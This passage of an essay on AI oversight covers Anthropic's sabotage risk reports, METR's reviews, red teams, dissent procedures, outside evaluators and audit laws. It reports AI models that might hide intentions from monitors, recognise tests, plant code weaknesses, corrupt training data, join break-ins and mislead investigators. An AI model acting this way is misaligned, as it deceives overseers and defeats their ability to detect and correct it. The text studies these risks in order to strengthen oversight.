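In October 2025 Anthropic published something close to a safety case for models it had already released. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own, against its developers' wishes, in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". They called it a risk report because they were describing the existing risk rather than arguing that it met a target set in advance, an approach close to what Haddon-Cave had wanted.

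The report covers nine routes to harm, such as leaving hidden weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of later models. The case against all of them rests on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

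Two groups of critics, Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, reviewed the report. Both saw unpublished evidence and accepted the conclusion about the level of risk, but they questioned some of the arguments and evidence.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) disagrees with Anthropic mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had assumed that a model with bad intentions would usually have to spell them out in its written reasoning, where a monitor could find them. METR thought Opus 4 might have learned to act on such intentions, or to recognise a test, without writing anything down. That would weaken both the second and third claims, because tests of the model's goals are less informative if it knows it is being tested. METR still thought this was unlikely to create a significant risk, mainly because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough.

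The review also changed the report. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, for example by penalising the model for expressing bad intentions, which could teach it to hide them. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems in an earlier version of its review, and 3 significant and 9 minor ones in the final version.

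METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, to find out whether they would say the same, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

The arrangement continued in 2026, when METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic revised the report, so METR reviewed both the February and March versions. METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk from automated research, and again published both an original and an updated review.

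Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The company judged the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors posed a significant risk with this model, but conceded that the same rigour wouldn't be enough for more capable ones.

In this report, Anthropic estimates separately how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. If each probability is 1 in 100, to use illustrative figures, the combined risk is 1 in 10,000. But both estimates rely partly on tests of how well the model can act covertly. If the model is better at this than the tests suggest, both estimates could be too low. If each probability is really 1 in 10, the combined risk is 1 in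 100. As in the earlier example, which used the same figures, a 10% chance of that single fault would raise the overall risk to about 1 in 900.

Anthropic also relied on experience with earlier models, arguing that it would have expected to see warning signs if any of them had been steadily pursuing dangerous goals. Yet by April, one of its models had already been involved in the January hacking incident, which nobody at the company noticed until August. That incident makes the absence of warning signs less reassuring, though it doesn't show that any model had a hidden goal. In its review the previous October, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and recording incidents to support this kind of argument.

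### Premortems

A team can also look for flaws before anyone has written a safety case. In a premortem, a technique popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, the team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. Before a release, the leader might ask everyone to imagine that six months have passed and someone has used the model to shut down a hospital's computers. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down possible reasons, then the group goes through them one at a time. An engineer who would hesitate to criticise her manager's plan can raise her doubts because everyone has to list reasons it might fail.

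In a 2007 article, Klein claimed that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. He cited a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. But their experiment measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct. The results also suggested that people gave more reasons because they treated the outcome as certain, and that placing it in the past made little difference. So a team could apparently get the same benefit by assuming that the plan *will* fail.

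Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the full technique on 178 people judging a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic at a university. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons or writing an ordinary critique did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident to begin with. If a team's plans work 70% of the time, falling from 95% to 80% confidence improves its calibration, but falling from 70% to 55% worsens it.

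A developer could find out which of these happens to its own teams by scoring the forecasts they make before and after each premortem. This would take a long time with only a few releases a year, but the method would also work for smaller decisions, such as changes to a monitoring system.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

In devil's advocacy, one member of a group has the job of arguing against the group's plan. Dialectical inquiry goes further by having a second group prepare a rival plan from opposite assumptions and debate the first. At an AI company, one group might plan a release assuming the model will stay within its instructions, and the other might plan one assuming it will look for ways round them.

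Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with ordinary consensus in groups of business students. Judges rated the recommendations from both methods more highly than those from consensus. But the consensus groups were more satisfied with their decisions and keener to work together again, which helps explain why organised dissent isn't more common in companies. When Charles Schwenk pooled the research in 1990, he found that devil's advocacy beat relying on an expert's unchallenged advice, but that dialectical inquiry didn't clearly do so. Most of these studies used ratings of written answers to business problems, so they don't show whether the decisions would have worked.

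A dissenter can be useful even when she is wrong. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged which of several lines matched another after hearing a group of actors all give the same wrong answer. They went along with the group about 37% of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, people followed the majority only about a quarter as often. Errors also fell sharply when one actor disagreed with the majority by choosing an even worse line. The disagreement seems to have made it easier for people to trust their own judgment.

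Asch's participants believed the dissenter meant what he said, whereas everyone knows a devil's advocate is playing a part. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether this difference matters. In experiments she and her colleagues published in 2001, groups came up with more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when someone had been told to disagree. People who faced a devil's advocate also tended to think of more reasons for the view they already held. A devil's advocate may even make a group overconfident, because the group believes it has considered the other side.

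Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found a similar difference when they had 201 employees and managers discuss a business decision in groups and choose further articles to read about it. Groups whose members really disagreed chose a more balanced set of articles than groups whose members agreed. Appointing a devil's advocate helped less than real disagreement did.

The best evidence that dissent improves decisions comes from tasks with a correct answer. In a 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups had to choose the best of several job candidates, but each member had only part of the information. Groups whose members initially disagreed chose the best candidate more often, even when nobody had favoured that candidate at first. These groups also discussed the facts longer and more thoroughly. Disagreement can thus help counter groups' tendency to neglect facts known to only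 one member.

A developer should therefore choose critics who already have doubts, instead of rotating the job among staff. If nobody on the team has doubts, it can look in other departments or outside the company. An assigned devil's advocate is probably still better than no critic, as the earlier studies suggest, provided the group doesn't treat her speech as proof that it has listened.

### OpenAI's dissent reports

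In September 2026 OpenAI proposed making written dissent part of the approval of training. The company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning of a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI systems develop complicated new behaviour at each level of ability and are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

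Under the OpenAI guidelines that 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the team responsible for a training run would write the safety case. A different employee would then write a dissent report, identifying flaws in the case and estimating the risk separately. The training team would have to reply. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the run. If someone later found a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI would start a plan to pause all affected runs.

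Requiring a reply before the decision is a good idea. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they expect to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know, but only if they haven't yet committed themselves. Once they have, they mostly look for ways to defend what they have done. People who know what their audience wants to hear also tend to say it, so OpenAI's teams may write weaker replies if they know that the leaders want the run to go ahead.

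Several vetoes, like several safety checks, add little if they all fail for the same reason, such as every holder worrying about the same deadline. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz welcomes the vetoes but would also give them to the board and technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. More vetoes would, however, block more safe runs.

Mowshowitz also worries about listing dangers one by one, because a list leaves out the dangers nobody has thought of. OpenAI's post has a heading for "Dissents (pre-mortems)". A real premortem with a whole team might find some of the missing dangers, but a report by one employee is closer to devil's advocacy.

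OpenAI had begun to use safety cases by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before the model goes to customers. OpenAI could show whether the dissent reports change anything by publishing how many led to a change in a training run, even if it kept the reports secret.

### Red teams

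A red team attacks a plan or system instead of criticising it. Armies have long used red teams in war games, where one side plays the enemy. If a red team succeeds, as OpenAI's attacking agents did in September, it produces a concrete failure, which is harder to explain away than an objection.

But people can ignore a red team too. In 2002 the American military held a large war game called Millennium Challenge. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general playing the enemy commander, used motorcycle couriers to keep his messages from being intercepted and sank 16 American warships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships, restricted what he could do, and continued. They had some reason to carry on, since thousands of troops were waiting to practise other parts of the exercise, but Van Riper thought they had fixed the result and stepped down in protest.

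A red team that finds nothing is also easy to misinterpret, because it may have attacked only part of the system. Three days after Anthropic published its risk report on Mythos Preview, it corrected the section on monitoring to say that the red team had tested only one key component of the system, so readers of the first version could easily have been too reassured.

A useful red-team report includes what the team attacked, how long it tried, how skilled its members were and what they weren't allowed to do. The developer should also decide beforehand who will act on a successful attack. Otherwise, the people planning the release may treat a serious weakness found by the team as just another item on a list.

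### Protecting people who object

Real dissenters are more useful than assigned ones, but they take a greater risk. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which draws on messages seen by The New York Times. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

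This account matters because OpenAI's own summary of the breach contains no direct evidence of deadline pressure. The account suggests that at least some warnings reached the right people, who decided speed was more important. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes reports about safety seriously and has internal channels for them.

Research on fraud gives some idea of what dissenters can expect. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Among the cases in which an employee had exposed the fraud under his own name, 82% of these employees said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Money seems to help. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of what it recovers, employees uncovered 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. (Healthcare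 differs from other industries in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.)

Such laws are harder to apply to AI safety than to fraud, because a dangerous decision may be legal. A California law in force since January 2026 partly deals with this. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among the people staff can safely report to.

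Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI accused the three of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside evaluator, without following proper procedures, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. A manager at OpenAI said the company doesn't fire people for raising concerns.

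In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni reply that they acted within their jobs and the company's norms at the time. They say OpenAI was still working out its rules for the investigation while it was under way. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company needs to protect secrets, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule.

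The dismissals could discourage dissent even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Colleagues who don't know which rule the three researchers broke may decide it is safest not to talk to evaluators at all, or not to write a harsh dissent report. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would protect both the company's secrets and its critics, because employees would have less need to guess what they may share.

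## Outside evaluators, auditors and regulators

Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. An outside evaluator is a body, separate from the developer, that tests models or investigates incidents. Its staff may notice faults that employees have got used to, and a delayed release doesn't cost them a bonus. But if they work for the developer, they can come to see the evidence as the developer does.

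Even people who want to be accurate favor their own side. In a 1995 experiment, the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues had pairs of people read the file of a real lawsuit, one as the injured plaintiff and the other as the defendant, and paid them for accurately guessing what a judge would award. The plaintiffs guessed about $18,600 more than the defendants when both knew their roles before reading, and about $6,900 more when they learned their roles afterward.

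The value of an outside check therefore depends on five conditions:

1. who selects the evaluator
2. who pays it
3. what it may see
4. what it may publish
5. what follows from its findings

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on these conditions comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires some polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Under the original rules, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so auditors knew they could lose the next contract if they reported high emissions.

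Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They picked about half of the factories at random for a new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
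- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the main problem was the incentives rather than the auditors themselves.

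Under the old system, a clean report was almost no evidence that a factory complied. Of every 100 factories, 59 broke the limit, but auditors reported only 7 as over it. Even if all 7 reports were correct, 52 of the 93 factories with clean reports (56%) were breaking the limit. If the new rules cut those 52 false reports by 80%, to about 10, only about 10 of the remaining 51 clean reports (20%) would be wrong.

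Factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts. The regulator could close a plant that broke the rules, and better audits would probably have achieved much less without that threat.

More checking doesn't help much if the checkers inspect the wrong places. In a second experiment, published in 2018, the same team doubled the rate of government inspections at some Gujarat factories, and compliance rose only slightly. The extra inspections went to factories chosen at random, whereas the regulator's officers had already been visiting the ones they suspected. An AI evaluator who can examine only what the developer provides can't follow up suspicions in this way.

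The first experiment changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the engineers' repeat measurements would be a second team that reran a random sample of an evaluator's tests.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate much of the work of certifying an aircraft to the manufacturer's employees. They act on the FAA's behalf, but the manufacturer pays them. The FAA delegates partly because it doesn't have enough staff and partly because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best.

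Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. A US House committee later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software switched on by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

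These employees had seen the evidence, but Boeing controlled their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA's own specialists weren't fully independent either, and the committee described cases in which FAA managers had overruled them in Boeing's favour.

Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes, since the FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. That gives the agency more say over who is chosen, but the manufacturer still pays these employees.

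### Evaluators at AI companies

Evaluators of frontier models mostly work by agreement with the developer. The table compares four arrangements, including one with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture.

| Evaluator | Who selects it | Who pays | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI | No fee from OpenAI, which gave free use of a model | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and some staff | Findings, after OpenAI removed non-public details |
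| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic | METR's donors | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with some exceptions | Findings without approval, after narrow redactions |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Access like an employee's, as announced | Not settled when Anthropic announced the deal |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers decide whether to cooperate | British government | What developers agree to share | Its results, within those agreements |

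As far as the published terms show, none of these arrangements obliges the developer to act on what the evaluator finds.

#### Six days at OpenAI

Fortune notes that OpenAI published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face break-in on the same day as METR and Redwood's 91-page analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the outside investigation in unusual detail. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and agreed to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the company had investigated the incident or whether its planned fixes would help, so the staff decisions that let the tests continue were largely outside the investigation.

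METR had already listed what a thorough investigation would need, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run every model involved, and searches of the training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). At OpenAI, the investigators got many transcripts and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either, and their scope didn't include how the behaviour arose in training.

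The investigators had planned to stay for two days. OpenAI had found the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so that set might have given a misleading picture of the other agents. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them 1,196 more transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. To check for gaps, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that their transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have had a much weaker basis for their conclusions.

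The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, calling such tools "super, super unreliable". A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* thought this method would fail completely if AI models were scheming together. Another agreed that the limits were surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had twice extended the investigators' access.

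OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in the report that OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model, and say they know of no other important redactions that they couldn't describe. They call the exercise an excellent precedent. It established facts that OpenAI might not have looked for or published, but OpenAI still chose which questions an outsider could answer.

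#### METR at Anthropic

METR's access to Anthropic improved quickly. In the summer it reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) sets out the terms at the start. The reviewers saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it didn't use the veto or redact anything.

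In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for evaluators to publish "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said that account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

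On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' design. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Newer evaluators get less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological part of the August report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

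These terms are much better than the summer's, but Anthropic can presumably offer worse ones when they expire. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal authority, and even they can grow too close to the people they watch. After the 2008 financial crisis, the finance professor David Beim reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision of banks. One employee reported having seen examiners start to side with the bank within three weeks.

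Anthropic signed a separate agreement with METR in September to investigate the break-ins by its Claude models. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended. According to Anthropic, employees may share confidential information with METR, which can also see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. It published two other reports about Anthropic in November, which are separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

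#### Who is independent enough?

Faculty was Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is paying for the work but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The agreement isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Accenture will work with other developers.

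On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The signatories want evaluators to have no significant other business with frontier developers and to accept no payment that depends on what they find. Accenture seems to fail the first condition, because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic under which about 30,000 of its staff would be trained on Claude. Anthropic's payments can meet the second condition if they don't depend on the findings, but Accenture could still lose a valuable customer.

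METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and its funders include the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But it still depends on developers, which give it access to models and free tokens to run them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. There are only a few frontier developers, so if METR lost access to one, it would lose much of what it studies.

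Personal ties are another possible source of bias. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field where most people with the right knowledge learned it at an AI developer. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Choosing evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, won't help much until there are more to choose from.

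The UK AI Security Institute doesn't depend on developers for money because the government funds it. It can also report bad news, as it did after an incident during its tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5. But no British law requires developers to give it their models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the developers.

### METR's finding on faster AI research

METR's November reports are an example of an evaluator reaching an important conclusion and the developer deciding what to do about it. METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (1.9 times based on benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the increase to AI.

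That is close to the doubling in speed that Anthropic's policy sets as one threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks they may already have crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't write the report, thought the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration had been crossed by November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

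METR could publish this conclusion, but only Anthropic could declare that it had reached the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that the company would publish its own analysis. If Anthropic had disagreed with METR, the only effect might have been bad publicity.

### Evidence before verification

Outsiders also found it hard to check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

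Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verifying safety claims is premature. Developers rarely make claims precise enough to prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor who certifies a vague claim with an unproven test adds little. Cotra wants outside evaluators to work more like scientists, by suggesting hypotheses about the risk, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as they can.

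She expects three benefits. Developers could copy one another's safety methods, which they can't easily share in private. Scientists who don't profit from faster AI could help set standards. And outsiders could judge the evaluators themselves, making it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one. In Gujarat, engineers exposed false readings by repeating the measurements, and published evidence lets other researchers make similar checks. Anthropic made this possible for one of its break-ins, the Mythos 5 incident, by releasing the full transcript.

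However, evaluators can already verify some of the claims developers make, such as having switched on a monitor, fixed a known weakness or kept a model off the internet. They can do this before anyone settles how to measure the risk of losing control. These checks are useful even if they can't show that the safeguards are sufficient. Cotra doesn't oppose such work but worries it will distract people from finding out how large the risk is.

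Publishing evidence can also do harm. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This argument is serious in the case of the November report, because a precise explanation of why Anthropic's research had sped up might help competitors speed up too. The argument is weaker for evidence about how often a monitor misses bad behaviour, because competitors could use that evidence to make their own models safer.

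Attackers could also use that evidence. A published method for evading a monitor might help someone misuse a model before the developer fixed the problem. Evaluators who hold unpublished evidence are targets as well. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but embedded staff will have more of it to protect.

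Some evidence could be published later, once competitors have made the same discovery or the developer has fixed the weakness. Where evidence must stay secret, a second evaluator or a government body could check whether it supports the first evaluator's conclusion. That wouldn't give outside scientists what Cotra wants them to have, but it would be better than trusting one team's reading of evidence that nobody else can see.

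Developers may publish safety results late or not at all if the decision is left to them. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1.

### Audit laws and the White House accord

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of the examples here. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents. If these aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, who can get access to the source code. It can restrict or recall a model and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

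The Commission can choose evaluators, require access and impose consequences, and its staff don't depend on the developer for their pay. Its findings might not be published, because officials must protect trade secrets. Legal access is useful only if the Commission has people who can interpret what they see.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. This makes some information public, but mainly the developer's own account. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI was earning about $1 million every half hour at the end of 2025, so publicity about a violation would probably hurt it more than the fine.

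Illinois's SB 315 focuses on independent audits. A legal duty to have an audit stops a developer from skipping it, but if the developer still picks and pays the auditor, the law recreates the system that failed in Gujarat.

Two California bills from 2025 take different approaches. SB 813, as introduced, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would give certified developers some protection in court. That protection would reward developers for getting certified, but they could choose whichever certifier seemed most lenient. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and give people a way to report misconduct. This would make bad auditors easier to identify, but developers could still choose among the registered ones.

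The voluntary accord that President Trump presented in September 2026 encourages AI companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as CNBC reports. It guarantees none of the five conditions. A company can choose and pay its auditor, decide what the auditor sees and ignore the result. The accord may still make it embarrassing for a signatory to have no auditor.

In a system closer to the Gujarat reform, developers would pay into a common fund and a regulator would assign evaluators from a list. Developers could object to an evaluator who had recently worked for a competitor, but they couldn't choose their own. Because so few evaluators are qualified, the regulator might at first have little choice about whom to assign.

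### Biases of regulators

A law can move decisions from the developer to a regulator, but regulators have biases too. In regulatory capture, an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that we should expect this, because companies have much to gain from lobbying the agency, while each member of the public has only a little to lose.

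Regulators can be captured without being corrupt. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) studied American banks that federal and state regulators took turns examining under identical rules. The federal regulators lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often. The researchers found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. Their leniency seemed to come from greater concern for the local economy and, to some extent, from having fewer resources. A government that sees AI as a race against China could be lenient out of a similar concern for its own AI industry.

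Regulators also depend on developers for expertise. If only the developer can explain what a test result means, officials will tend to start from its explanation, much as a reviewer starts from an AI's answer. The EU has a panel of independent scientists who can alert the Commission to a risk, which gives officials a second opinion. Hiring from the industry helps too, but former employees may bring its assumptions with them.

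Agencies and legislatures also respond to the latest scandal. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency had about 75 of its own experts compare 31 environmental problems. They found that the agency's priorities matched public concern better than they matched the experts' estimates of risk. Toxic waste dumps, which had been in the news for years, got far more attention than indoor radon, a gas that causes lung cancer. After the AI break-ins of 2026, regulators may concentrate on keeping AI agents off the internet and neglect biological weapons.

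Fear of blame can also make regulators too cautious. The victims of a dangerous medicine are much easier to identify than the people who die waiting for a regulator to approve a good one. Similarly, an official who delays a useful AI system may face less criticism than one who approves a harmful system.

Legislatures often don't act until there is a scandal. In 1938, the United States began requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. A law passed in haste after an AI incident may target the wrong problems, but if legislatures wait for calm, they may never pass one. One answer is to require a review of the law after a few years, when people can see what it missed.

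### Institutionalised distrust

The legal scholar Johann Laux, who also studied automation bias in the AI Act, proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He calls this institutionalised distrust and takes the idea from democratic theory, which holds that elections and courts make it reasonable to trust a government because they don't assume that it is good. He sets out six principles:

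- **Justification:** whoever sets up an oversight system must give reasons and evidence that the overseers can do the job.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors serve for limited periods, so they have less reason to please a developer in order to get repeat business.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide together, so one biased or corrupt member can do less damage.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** no oversight body has unlimited authority, and others with similar technical skill can check it.
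- **Justiciability and accountability:** people can appeal against decisions, and courts can hold overseers responsible when they fail.
- **Transparency:** the public can find out how oversight works, how well it performs and whether overseers use AI themselves.

The six principles cover most of the five conditions. Limited terms weaken a developer's control over selection, while appeals and courts create consequences for bad oversight. None of the principles directly settles who should pay, and the Gujarat experiment suggests this is a serious omission. However, a critic could use the demand for justification to ask whether a paid auditor can be honest.

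The principles can also conflict. An evaluator who has spent a year inside Anthropic knows where to look, and rotation would replace them with someone who has to learn that from scratch. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum level of competence, but that is difficult when few people are qualified. Committee members can also reinforce one another's errors. The AI Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, and Laux thinks a third would be needed to gain much from combining their judgements.

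Laux wrote the principles mainly for public bodies, where officials owe citizens an explanation. A private evaluator at a private company owes an explanation only if a contract or a law requires it. Even then, Laux argues, publishing information isn't enough unless ordinary people can understand it. Specialists can learn a lot from METR and Redwood's 91 pages on the Hugging Face break-in, but few of the people such an incident might affect will read them.

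## Citizens' assemblies, public deliberation and reversible decisions

A citizens' assembly gives a few dozen ordinary people time and help to understand a subject before they judge it, so it can involve people who would never read a 91-page technical report. Most members know far less about AI than METR's staff do, but they have no model to release and no career in the field to protect. A large group can also make up for some of what each member doesn't know, if its members don't all make the same mistake.

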